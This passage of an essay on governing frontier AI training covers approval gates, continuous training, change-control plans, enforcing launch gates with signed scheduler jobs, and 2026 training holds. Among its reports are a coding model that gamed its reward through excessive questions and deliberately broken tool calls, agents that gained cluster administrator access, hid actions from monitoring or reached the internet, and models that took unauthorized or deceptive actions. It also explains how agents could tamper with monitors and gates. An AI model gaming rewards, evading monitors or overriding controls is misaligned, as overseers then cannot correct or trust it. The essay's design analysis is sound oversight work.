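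The checklist had a much larger test in Ontario, after the province required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, and the risk of complications was 3.86% before and 3.82% after. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with a modest benefit, up to a 20% fall in the odds of death, but not with anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

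The most likely explanation is that staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without making the checks. The eight hospitals had local teams to introduce the checklist and researchers who watched how staff used it, while Ontario's hospitals had to report compliance and reported that it was nearly complete. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that staff there probably weren't really using the checklist.

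But there are other explanations. Ontario's patients already had fewer complications, so there was less to prevent. Neither study had a control group, so the earlier gains could partly reflect other improvements or the effect of being watched. Together, the studies show that near-universal compliance on paper can coexist with little or no measurable benefit, though they don't prove that a checklist works when people take it seriously. An AI company that counted only signatures would not notice if its checks had no benefit.

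The evidence from software is even less favourable to approval by someone outside the team. DORA, a research programme that is now part of Google Cloud, surveys people in the software industry. Its 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report found that organizations that required an outside board or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. It found no evidence that formal outside approval was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development and that automated tests catch problems early.

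This is a survey, so it can't establish that approval boards cause poor performance. Organizations with fragile software may be more likely to create them. But the result makes sense, because a board member reads a form about a change, knows less about it than the team that wrote it, and has many other forms to read. Delay also encourages teams to combine changes into larger releases, and a waiting period for new models can have the same effect.

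Surgical teams make their checks with the patient in front of them and can act at once on what they find. An AI authorizer is more like the board, because she is outside the work and depends on what others write. But she makes a few large decisions a year, while the board makes many small ones, and a mistake may be much harder to undo than a faulty software update, so the company can justify giving her more time. As surgical teams do, she could hold the review with the people who will carry out the work, in this case those starting the run, and have them demonstrate the monitors and the stop command instead of describing them.

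### What naming one person adds

Naming an authorizer makes somebody answerable for the decision. Accountability may also make that person more careful. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had students and commercial pilots perform simulated flight tasks with automated aids. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

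However, feeling accountable is different from being held accountable. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes a study in airline-style cockpits in which experimenters told some pilots they would have to account for their performance. This had no significant effect. Only the pilots' own sense of accountability was associated with better results, a link the researchers found in a later analysis. That may be because careful pilots feel more accountable, not because the feeling makes them careful. A company that puts a name on a form does roughly what the experimenters did. It may get more from asking the authorizer to defend her reasons to people who know the subject.

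A record is a more certain benefit, but it requires more than a signature. If the authorizer writes down what she read, whom she questioned, what she expected and why she agreed, an investigator can later compare her account with what happened. The company can also learn from it. For example, if she has signed ten launches and seven produced models much more capable than she predicted, she and the company have a reason to distrust her next prediction.

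A named authorizer may not know enough to judge what they are signing. Other fields examine people before relying on their judgement, as the US nuclear regulator does with reactor operators. Bodkin and colleagues point out that those fields, unlike AI, have well-understood theory behind their systems. A qualifying exam for authorizers could still test whether they can read an evaluation, find what is missing from a safety case and recognize the limits of a sandbox test.

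The named authorizer also needs enough time to review each proposal. If she has an hour for a proposal that A's agents took a month to prepare, she will probably read the summary and sign. The company could set a minimum review period, limit the number of decisions per authorizer, and appoint a qualified deputy so that nobody has to sign in a hurry when she is on holiday.

A signature may do harm if the person signing can't refuse, because the company gets someone to blame and can still do as it likes. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they could neither understand nor control. An authorizer is in that position if her bonus depends on the launch date or her manager can overrule her without leaving a record. For her signature to be a real check, she needs protection from retaliation, and anyone who overrules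 her should have to sign in her place.

These needs are hard to meet in one person. A chief scientist can refuse a run without fearing for his job, but he may have little time to read the evidence and strong reasons to want the model. A specialist may have the time and knowledge but not the standing to stop a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One practical compromise is for the specialist to examine the proposal and write an opinion that nobody may edit, while the chief scientist signs and has to answer each of the specialist's objections in writing.

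## What becomes of the gates when training never stops?

Under continuous training, a company keeps updating a model's weights and putting the new ones to use, with no clear end to the run. An authorizer may then have neither a launch proposal nor a finished model to question the team about. One approval at the launch gate can authorize an unlimited amount of later change, and at the promotion gate, new weights may go into use before anyone has had time to look at them.

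### Weights that change while they are in use

Ordinary reinforcement learning already works partly this way, because the copies of the model that attempt the tasks receive updated weights throughout the run. The model acting in the last week of a run therefore differs somewhat from the one that acted in the first week.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains why the acting copies need fresh weights. Let *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) be the probability that a model with weights *θ* takes action *a* in situation *s*, and let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for doing so. The change in the weights that most quickly raises the average reward, *J*, points in the direction

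∇*J*(*θ*) = E[∇ log *π*(*a* | *s*, *θ*) × *R*(*s*, *a*)]

where E means the average over the situations the model meets and the actions it takes in them. In words, training makes well-rewarded actions more likely and punished ones less likely. But the average has to run over the current model's own actions. After one update, the recorded actions come from the previous model, and the formula no longer strictly holds.

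Engineers can tolerate slightly old data, but reinforcement learning would be impractical if someone had to approve every new set of weights before it could be used. A sealed run doesn't need those approvals. The copies' work inside it serves only to train the model itself, so nobody has yet adopted the new weights for research, and the launch and access decisions can cover the whole run.

The difficulty starts when the copies that generate the training data are also doing real work. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, trains its Tab model this way. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. A suggestion with probability *p* of being accepted has an expected reward of *p* − 0.25, so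 the model learns to make suggestions only when the estimated chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to send out a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent, which can read files, run commands and change code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the process in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It adjusts all the weights, runs the new checkpoint through automated tests, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues mention no human sign-off.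 In a comparison on live users, the improved model's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

This kind of training also conflicts with an access gate. OpenAI wants its frontier training to have no live internet access, but Composer learns from what it does on customers' own computers, which Cursor can't seal off.

### A recommender that updates by the minute

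Recommender systems, which choose the videos or advertisements a person sees, go further. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that keeps training a model after it goes into service. The training machines read a live stream of clicks and likes, and regularly copy the updated weights to the machines that serve users.

ByteDance doesn't copy the whole model from the training machines at once, because a model can take up several terabytes. The weights for particular users and items change quickly, so it copies the recently changed ones at intervals measured in minutes. If 100,000 entries change in a minute, it sends about 400 megabytes. The rest of the network changes more slowly, and ByteDance copies it once a day, when traffic is low. The model that serves users is therefore a mixture of new and older weights that may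 never have existed together on the training machines. Before authorizing "the new weights", a person would have to decide which weights that term covers.

ByteDance has a commercial reason to update its models often. In a simulation on a week of advertising data, Liu and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. A model that stopped learning scored about 79.4%. Updating every five hours raised the score to 79.66%, every hour to 79.78%, and every half hour to 79.80%. The five-hour schedule achieved about two-thirds of the half-hour schedule's gain, so in this test a company would have lost little by updating less often. Continuous training had a much larger advantage in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, beating ordinary training by 14 to 18% on each of seven days, but that test didn't compare different intervals.

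A recommender won't design its successor. Monolith matters here because it shows that engineers can already run a large commercial system without distinct versions.

### Models that learn during a session

In test-time training, a model changes its weights in response to the current question or session, so each session can have its own weights. According to Chen and colleagues, these changes typically last for the session, while changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely. If the roughly 30,000 agents at work on Anthropic's main internal platform learned this way (nothing published suggests that they do), the company would have about 30,000 slightly different models at any moment.

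Nobody could approve those models one by one. An authorizer could instead approve the procedure that updates them, if every copy must discard its changes when the session ends. The condition matters because changes that persist, or that the company merges back into the shared weights, can build on one another.

A fixed procedure can be enough for that. Clymer and colleagues describe "recursive learning", in which a model produces training data, trains on it, gets better at producing it, and repeats. They call this a speculative route to rapid improvement. If it works, no one has to redesign anything between rounds, so a launch authorizer who approves the procedure at the start has approved every round.

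### How common is this among frontier models?

The evidence is thin. In September 2025, Jain called Cursor's approach unusual and wrote that most other language model providers give users new models only in named releases every few months. That is one company's description of its competitors, and it is more than a year old. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders know only what frontier companies publish about their practice.

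Research interest is greater. Improvement during deployment was the largest category in Chen and colleagues' survey (393 of 1,250 papers), but many of those papers leave the weights frozen. The closest published case at a frontier developer is Anthropic's use of several late-training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, which is far from producing a new model every five hours.

Cursor still makes named releases. It built Composer 2.5 on the same openly available checkpoint as Composer 2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it seems to have restarted from that base instead of extending the line of live updates. A restart gives a company natural moments to decide whether to launch a training run and whether to promote the new weights. Continuous training is probably still the exception for frontier models. But it works in a commercial coding product, and much of AI research is coding, so a company could reasonably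 want research agents that learn from their daily work.

### 1,750 promotions a year

Suppose a company does this with its research model, A. The agents learn from how staff react to their work, and a new checkpoint takes over every five hours. The company would then adopt about 1,750 new sets of weights a year. This is an upper limit, because Cursor ships a new Composer "as often as" every five hours, and sometimes less often.

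Training would produce 67 of these checkpoints during a 14-day waiting period like the one Anthropic applies to new frontier models. If each checkpoint had to wait 14 days before generating data for the next, the cycle would grow from five hours to 341, and the company would produce about 26 checkpoints a year. If training continued during the wait, research would always run on weights 67 checkpoints old. Training on the older model's actions would defeat the purpose of the method, since Jackson and colleagues keep the cycle short so that the data comes from the model being trained or a very recent version of it.

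Suppose the authorizer drops the wait and decides whether to approve each checkpoint. At an hour each, about five decisions a day are a full-time job, with some of the work at night. She also has almost no evidence to base them on. If A solves 40% of a set of research tasks, and each checkpoint improves by 0.02 percentage points, two equally good versions, each tested on 500 fresh tasks, will typically differ by about three points by chance. That is about 150 times the real change, so she can't tell an ordinary checkpoint from a slightly worrying one, and her approval adds nothing to an automated test.

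If she approves only the first checkpoint, she never reviews the model that is doing the research at the end of the year. No single step would have looked important, but after 1,750 improvements of 0.02 points, A solves 75% of the tasks instead of 40%.

Composer's behaviour has drifted in this way. Part of its reward depended on the quality of its edits, and it learned that it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Asking is often sensible, but the reward never discouraged asking too much, and the share of replies with an edit kept falling. Cursor's staff caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

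In another case, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

As in OpenAI's July incident, nobody had changed the reward before either problem appeared, so a rule that sends reward changes back to the launch authorizer would have applied only to the repairs. A company that trains continuously would therefore need a quick way to approve corrections. Otherwise, staff would have to either pause the updates or keep training on a bad reward while they waited for the authorizer's signature.

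Any repair to the gates has to handle both slow drift of this kind and sudden gains. A small change in the weights can produce a sudden gain because small differences in reliability compound over a long task. If A gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it finishes 35% of such tasks, and at 97% per step it finishes 74%.

### Approval that expires

The simplest fix is to make the launch approval expire. If it lasts 30 days, it covers 144 checkpoints, and the authorizer makes 12 decisions a year instead of 1,750. She can spend several days on each one. If nobody renews the approval, A keeps working but stops learning, so a refusal doesn't halt research.

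Time is a poor measure of how much a model has learned, because a company that doubles its chips can do twice as much training in the same month. The approval should therefore also expire after a set number of operations. This limit is like a compute ceiling on a lineage, except that the authorizer renews it on a schedule.

Expiry catches slow drift only if she compares A with the version she first approved. In the example, A improves by about 2.9 points a month, which is within the noise of a 500-task test, so she may renew the approval forever if she compares each month's model only with the previous month's. The difference from the first approved version is almost nine points after three months and more than 11 after four. A larger test would show the drift sooner.

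Monthly review is slow to catch sudden gains. A gain at a random point in the month goes unreviewed for 15 days on average, and 72 more checkpoints can build on it in that time. More frequent reviews would reduce the delay but again require too many decisions.

### A limit on change

The company could instead let A learn until it has moved too far from the last version that a person approved. It could measure this by the distance between the two sets of weights. Suppose each update moves the weights by a distance *δ*. After *n* updates, the model is about √*n* × *δ* from its starting point if the updates point in random directions, and *n* × *δ* if they all point the same way.

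With a limit of 50*δ*, steady movement in one direction brings A back to the authorizer after 50 checkpoints, or about ten days. Random movement would typically take 2,500 checkpoints, or 17 months. The limit therefore separates a trend from noise well, but only if the company measures the total distance from the approved version, because a cap on the size of each step would never be reached, however far the model went.

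But the distance between weights is a poor measure of ability, as the ten-step task shows, so the company also needs a limit on test scores like the one for a scaffold gate. It could run 500 fresh research tasks on every checkpoint and stop the updates if the score rose more than ten points above the approved level. This would catch a sudden 15-point gain within a single cycle about 99% of the time, before the new checkpoint did any research. Slow drift of 0.02 points a checkpoint would reach the limit in roughly 100 days.

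A tighter limit would catch drift earlier but cause more false alarms. Even if A didn't improve, a five-point limit would stop about 20 checkpoints a year by chance. Staff could rerun the test after each alarm, which is much less work than reviewing every checkpoint.

The limit works only for abilities that someone thought to test. If the test consists of programming tasks and A suddenly becomes good at deceiving its monitors, the score might not change. Each approval also resets the limit. An authorizer who accepts five ten-point rises has let A's score go from 40% to 90%, and she ought to know that when she signs the fifth approval.

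### Sampled review and rollback

Random review can look for problems that the automated tests don't cover. Suppose the company picks one checkpoint in 50 and gives it a full promotion review, with new tests and a reading of what the agents have been doing. That makes about 35 reviews a year. If a fault appears at some checkpoint and persists, the chance that the reviewers haven't picked a faulty one after *n* checkpoints is

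(1 − 1/50)*ⁿ*

The chance of missing the fault falls below 5% after 149 checkpoints, or 31 days. If reviewers overlook the fault half the time, it takes about 62 days. Random review is reasonably suited to catching slow drift, since a drifting model stays drifted and gives reviewers repeated chances to notice, as long as they compare it with the original. Sudden gains can go unseen for weeks, so random review can supplement the automatic limit but can't replace it.

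After finding a fault, the company can return A to an earlier version only if it saved a copy of that version. ByteDance saves its training machines' state once a day, while some weights reach users every few minutes, so users can receive hundreds of versions between two saved copies. Daily copies are enough for ByteDance because it uses them to recover from crashed machines, and losing a day of learning on one machine in a thousand barely affected the recommendations. A company that wanted to investigate an AI researcher would have to keep every checkpoint that had done any work and record what each one did.

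Rolling back the weights also doesn't undo the work the model has already done. If A spent 31 days writing training code before the reviewers noticed a problem, that code is still in use after the rollback, and someone would have to review it or throw it away. A bad week for a product like Tab means some unhelpful suggestions, and returning to last week's model mostly solves the problem, but a research model's output may already have been used to build its successor.

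### A frozen copy for research

This suggests letting the product model keep learning from customers while AI research runs on a frozen copy that an authorizer has approved. The company might replace the copy every 90 days, after 432 product checkpoints. The promotion gate then works as it does for ordinary models, with four decisions a year, and a waiting period makes sense again because each new copy is a finished model.

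Drift or a sudden gain in the product model cannot affect research until someone has reviewed it. The authorizer still has to compare each new copy with the first copy as well as the previous one, because the product model they come from keeps drifting. If the product model suddenly becomes a much better researcher, customers will have the improved model before the company's own research group does.

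The faster the live model improves, the more research the company loses by using the frozen copy. If the live model becomes 10% faster at research over the 90 days, the frozen copy is 5% behind on average, and the company loses about four days of progress each quarter. If the live model doubled its speed, the company would do a third less research than it could have, and the pressure to make an exception would be strong.

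Exceptions could also happen without anyone deciding to allow them, if engineers used the live product on training code or its answers ended up in the next research model's training data. The company would have to block the product from those projects and log which model wrote what.

Freezing also prevents the research agents from learning as they work. The company can still collect staff reactions to the frozen copy for a few weeks, train on them in one batch, and submit the result for promotion. This would fit the two-gate rule well, but training on older data is harder. Jackson and colleagues warn that it increases the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it is useful. Whether that is a serious problem for a research model is unknown. For now it seems acceptable, since most providers apparently still train on fixed datasets.

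### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators address the same problem differently, by approving some changes in advance. A company whose software reads scans or monitors patients will want to retrain it as new data comes in, but significant changes to a medical device generally need a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022, Congress let the agency approve a predetermined change plan along with the device, so the company can make the changes in the plan without another submission.

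FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency wants in such a plan for devices that use AI. The agency issued the current edition in August 2025. The recommendations aren't binding, and a company may propose another approach that meets the law.

A plan has a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify. The company also has to say how often it expects to update the device, from once a year or less to continuously, and whether software will make the updates without human involvement. The agency is willing to consider automatic updates but says they add complexity, and it suggests that companies define "boundaries or guardrails" for them.

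The protocol states in advance what test result a new version must achieve. If the version fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the failure and doesn't make the change. A company that departs from the protocol usually needs a new submission to the FDA, even for a change that the plan lists. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in its protocol. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

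Several of these provisions deal with slow drift. The company tests each new version against the original device and the latest one, and assesses the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. A similar rule applies to new products, many of which reach the American market because the maker shows that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new product with the version that the FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, each comparison in a series could allow a little more change.

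The FDA also asks what prevents developers from learning too much about test data that they use repeatedly. This would be a serious problem with 1,750 checkpoints a year. A company that kept whichever checkpoints scored best on the same hidden test would gradually select models that happened to suit that test, even if nobody trained on the questions.

The most useful example for sudden gains is a patient monitor that sounds an alarm when someone in intensive care becomes unstable. Under the plan, the company can retrain the software to give fewer false alarms, provided it still detects instability about as well as before. After one round of retraining, the company notices that the software can also predict instability before it begins. The plan doesn't cover this ability or include a way to test it. The company wants to add prediction to the device's approved uses, so it has to make a new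 submission.

A similar clause would be valuable for AI research, but it would need a different trigger. In the FDA's example, the company returns to the agency because it wants to make a new claim about its product. An AI company can use a new research ability for months without claiming anything, so its plan would have to require a stop when staff notice the ability or tests reveal it, however the company intends to use it. The example also depends on someone noticing a new ability, which is less likely when a model can do thousands of different things.

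### The European version

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, which must be assessed before they go on the market. A change that may affect whether the system complies with the Act normally requires a new assessment. Under *Recital 128*, automatic changes to a system that keeps learning should not count as a "substantial modification" if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The Act's definition of that term, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, likewise refers to changes "not foreseen or planned" in the initial assessment.

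A provider can't rely on the exemption for a change it didn't foresee, so an unexpected gain that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose would call for a new assessment. The recital doesn't define how specific the provider's description has to be. If "the system will become more accurate" were enough, slow drift could continue for years without one. The provision also concerns high-risk systems, and a model that only does AI research inside the company that built it may fall outside the Act.

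### What a plan for a research model could contain

The medical approach could be adapted to model A by combining it with the other repairs:

| Part of the plan | Patient monitor | Research model A |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Fewer false alarms | Fewer broken tool calls, faster answers, better use of the company's code |
| Limits | Detection of instability stays within a set margin | Research score at most ten points above the approved version; no new tools, network access or rewards |
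| Test of each version | Unseen patient data, compared with the original and the latest version | Fresh research and safety tasks, compared with the same two versions |
| If a version fails | Record the failure and don't make the change | Keep the current weights and tell the authorizer |
| Unplanned ability | New submission to use it as a selling point | Stop the updates as soon as anyone finds it |
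| End of approval | When the company wants changes outside the plan | The same, or after 30 days or a set amount of compute |

The authorizer then approves a range of possible models instead of one, and she can judge that range well only if it is narrow. The maker of a patient monitor can say what better performance would mean because the device has one job. A research model is meant to do many kinds of work that nobody has specified, and the improvement its owner most wants, better AI research, is the one the promotion gate exists to control. If a plan permits "better research" without quantifying it, approving the plan amounts to approving the first checkpoint and never reviewing a later one.

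The company also has an interest in a wide plan, because it loses time whenever training goes outside the plan. If A's agents draft the plan, as they draft other proposals, they will probably know better than the authorizer which limits A is likely to reach. She should set the limits on research ability herself and ask someone other than the drafters to choose the tests.

A change plan therefore suits a product model better than one that does AI research. For the research model, a frozen copy with a full review a few times a year is easier to understand and fails more safely, since research continues on older weights if nobody signs. The plan becomes more attractive if learning on the job makes research models so much better that no company will freeze them. The automatic limit on research ability would then be the plan's most important part, because it is the only one of these repairs that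 can stop a sudden gain within hours while the research model keeps learning.

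## Can the rule be enforced, and have developers held runs back?

Every gate described so far works only if an unsigned job can't start, and a written rule doesn't guarantee that. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of Anthropic, reports that one of its author's coding agents ignored a rule written in capitals in its instruction file and twice sent code to a shared repository. The essay concludes that "rules are requests and hooks in code are laws". A hook is software that runs before an action and can block it. Similarly, the launch gate needs a cluster that won't start a large job without a person's signature.

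### What turns a policy into a gate

Ordinary computer security provides most of what is needed to enforce the rule. Suppose A's agents want to train B. They submit a file that specifies the starting weights, code, data, reward and maximum compute. Software reduces the file to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The authorizer signs the fingerprint with a key stored on a physical device that she carries, so an agent that has stolen her password still can't sign. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips, starts the job only if the signature is hers and the fingerprint matches the file. If the agents change the reward after she signs, the fingerprint no longer matches. Her device should show the main terms on its own screen, because an agent that controlled her laptop could display one proposal and submit another.

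Jobs below the size threshold would start without her key but draw on a fixed budget. The scheduler would also keep a running total for each lineage, so nobody could avoid needing her key by splitting a run into smaller jobs.

To enforce the promotion gate, the company needs a register of approved weights. Research servers would load only models whose fingerprints are on the register, and the authorizer would add each entry by signing it. Deleting an entry would stop research servers from loading that model again. Test servers could load unregistered models, but nothing those models produced could enter the company's code or training data.

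The company also needs compute accounts, which are used to compare the hours its chips worked with the hours that approved and exempt jobs should have used. Clymer and colleagues' call to detect unauthorized runs depends on such a comparison. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the accounts are accurate to within 1%, up to 720,000 chip-hours could go missing unnoticed. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, that is enough for about 10^24 operations, or a tenth of a 10^25 threshold. With a million chips, the same 1% error could leave a run at the threshold undetected every month, so a larger company needs more accurate accounts. Someone could also label a training job as customer service for an existing model. The hours would then match, so an auditor would have to check what the chips were doing.

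None of this helps if AI agents can edit the scheduler, the register or the accounts. These should run on separate machines, under accounts that no agent can use, and any change to them should require two people. This is hard to do. Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters in July, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later described more security holes in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

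Third-party software is another risk. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

Anthropic is reducing such risks by replacing outside software with its own. It now also requires staff to train and run its most sensitive models on clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The clusters are meant to prevent theft, but they would be a sensible place for a launch gate because few people or agents can start jobs there. But Claude has sped up development of the new software, and a company that uses agents this way could end up with a gate written by the agents the gate is supposed to stop.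 The part that checks signatures is small enough for people to write themselves.

A company could test its gate much as OpenAI tested its sandboxes, by telling its strongest agents to start a large job without a signature, load an unregistered model, or erase an entry from the accounts. It would need to repeat the test with each new model, because a gate that stops one model may not stop the next.

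### A theoretical reason to keep the gate out of reach

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) examines what lasting self-improvement requires. Its formal results bear on where an authorization gate should be, although the paper is not about designing one.

They start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation. Take any computable procedure *Q* that works on a program's description and some input *x*. The theorem guarantees that there is a program *p* for which

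*φₚ(x)* = *Q(p, x)*

where *φₚ(x)* is the output of *p* when it receives *x*. In other words, *p* behaves as if someone had handed *Q* a complete description of *p*. If *Q* is a procedure for simulating a program and writing a changed version of it, then *p* simulates and changes itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call the capacity for such self-simulation introspection, and they construct programs with it that can modify themselves completely.

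If the authorization check is a few lines inside *p*, and *p* can change every part of itself, then *p* can write a version without those lines. If the check is in a separate scheduler that *p* can't alter, every new version still has to pass it.

The paper also proves that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning no procedure can correctly judge every possible change. A company therefore can't replace its authorizer with a program that certifies all self-modifications, though it can still test particular ones or allow only a narrow range.

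These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. The program must have an adequate description of every relevant part of its own structure, including its weights if it is a language model, and it must be able to make changes to that structure. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no evidence that current models meet these conditions, and call the models only "quasi-introspective". Their claim that lasting self-improvement requires introspection is a hypothesis, based partly on an analogy with John von Neumann's work on machines that build copies of themselves.

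An agent doesn't have to understand itself to delete a check in its own code. It only needs permission to edit the file, which is a practical reason to put the gate outside that code. An agent can still tamper with an outside gate if it can break into the machine that runs it. The theorem is a reason to separate the gate from the system, but whether the separation holds depends on security.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

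Developers can stop large runs when they want to. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or models several times, and in each case the company made the decision itself.

| Hold | Trigger | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks of reinforcement learning, August | The Hugging Face break-in and signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking ability | Smaller training runs, tests, other research, customer products | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
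| OpenAI, its largest reinforcement-learning run, until 28 August | The same | Smaller training runs and tests | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic, some training environments, summer | Unauthorized actions by Claude during tests | Work outside those environments | The pause was to last while staff added live monitoring and hardened sandboxes |
| OpenAI, its most capable models, 11 days to 1 October | An agent reached the internet during training | Attacks by AI agents on OpenAI's own defences | Repairs, tighter network limits, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
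| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deceptive behaviour and acting without permission | Plans for more training from the same base model | OpenAI shelved the release |
| Anthropic, next pretraining run, November to January 2027 | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | Smaller research projects, existing products | Due to end in January if Anthropic is satisfied |

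OpenAI's August pause was mainly a reaction to an incident, though the evidence about Astra's hacking ability also contributed. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it "incurred great cost" in improving its safeguards. Experts told the magazine that computing for the break-in investigation alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

The hold on the largest run was closer to a gate, because OpenAI set requirements that had to be met before the work could go ahead. It's less clear whether the hold came before the run started. In August, OpenAI called it the "largest planned" run, which suggests that it had not begun. But in a later post, *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had "restarted" the run on 28 August. If that is right, the company had stopped a run that was already under way.

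The September pause was also a reaction, but the restart resembled a gate decision. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, after attacks by its own agents exposed weaknesses, OpenAI made repairs before it let reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models resume. OpenAI also says it found no internet route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is much better evidence than a written assurance that the agents are offline. But OpenAI judged the evidence itself and did not publish its account until 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

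The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra came at a release gate and did not follow a known break-in.

Anthropic's summer pauses followed incidents in which Claude broke into real organizations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet defined security criteria. Product teams temporarily stopped developing new features. The OpenAI researcher who posts as roon welcomed the two companies' pauses but wrote, according to Fortune (2026), "Next time let's do it proactively".

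Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run is the clearest launch decision of the year, because the company postponed a large run before it began and no incident forced it to. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved earlier. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

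Rojas also mentions that Anthropic has limited full internal deployment of one frontier model until it does more testing, which is close to a promotion gate. This gets less attention than the six-week delay, but it is the year's only known hold that kept a new model from some of the company's own work because of doubts about that particular model.

These cases show that developers can hold back large runs for weeks while continuing smaller work, but not how often a developer would refuse a run it badly wanted. Companies choose which holds to publicize, and nobody outside them knows how many risky proposals they approved.

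Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's delay happened, since the company is the only source for both the original and the new date. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had delayed a run by more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts this as evidence that the schedule changed somehow, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough for the run to begin.

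### Why hold back if a rival won't?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to require a pause or delay in training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's safety controls. Firstpost reports that the policy's third version removed this requirement. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the change came in February 2026, and Anthropic's explanation concerned what happens if one developer pauses alone.

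The old pledge had an advantage over the present delay because Anthropic made it before there was a particular model to hold back. But nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, and Anthropic removed it when its view of the competition changed. A company can abandon an internal launch gate in the same way.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, uses game theory to examine this problem. Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage of *r* to both players. If both start, the damage adds up to 2*r*. One player's results are then:

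| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Player starts | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Player holds back | −*r* | 0 |

Starting leaves a player better off by 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, so both players will start if *r* is less than 1. If *r* is also more than 1/2, both end up worse off than if neither had started, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. At *r* = 3/4, for example, each player gets −1/2 instead of 0. At *r* = 1/4, both gain by starting. At *r* = 3/2, neither should start even if the other does.

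However, self-improving AI might either always end in disaster or never do so, and nobody knows which. A second attempt would then add no risk, so each player would get 1 − *r* when both start. With *r* = 3/2, each player does best by matching the rival, whether the rival starts or holds back.

Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a duplex that may be so flammable that one lit candle could burn it down. Neither would take the risk if they lived alone, but giving up candles doesn't protect the house if the other neighbour lights them anyway. He suggests the neighbours might get into this situation gradually, by lighting small candles for years until only large ones are for sale. AI companies may likewise expect each other to keep going because they always have.

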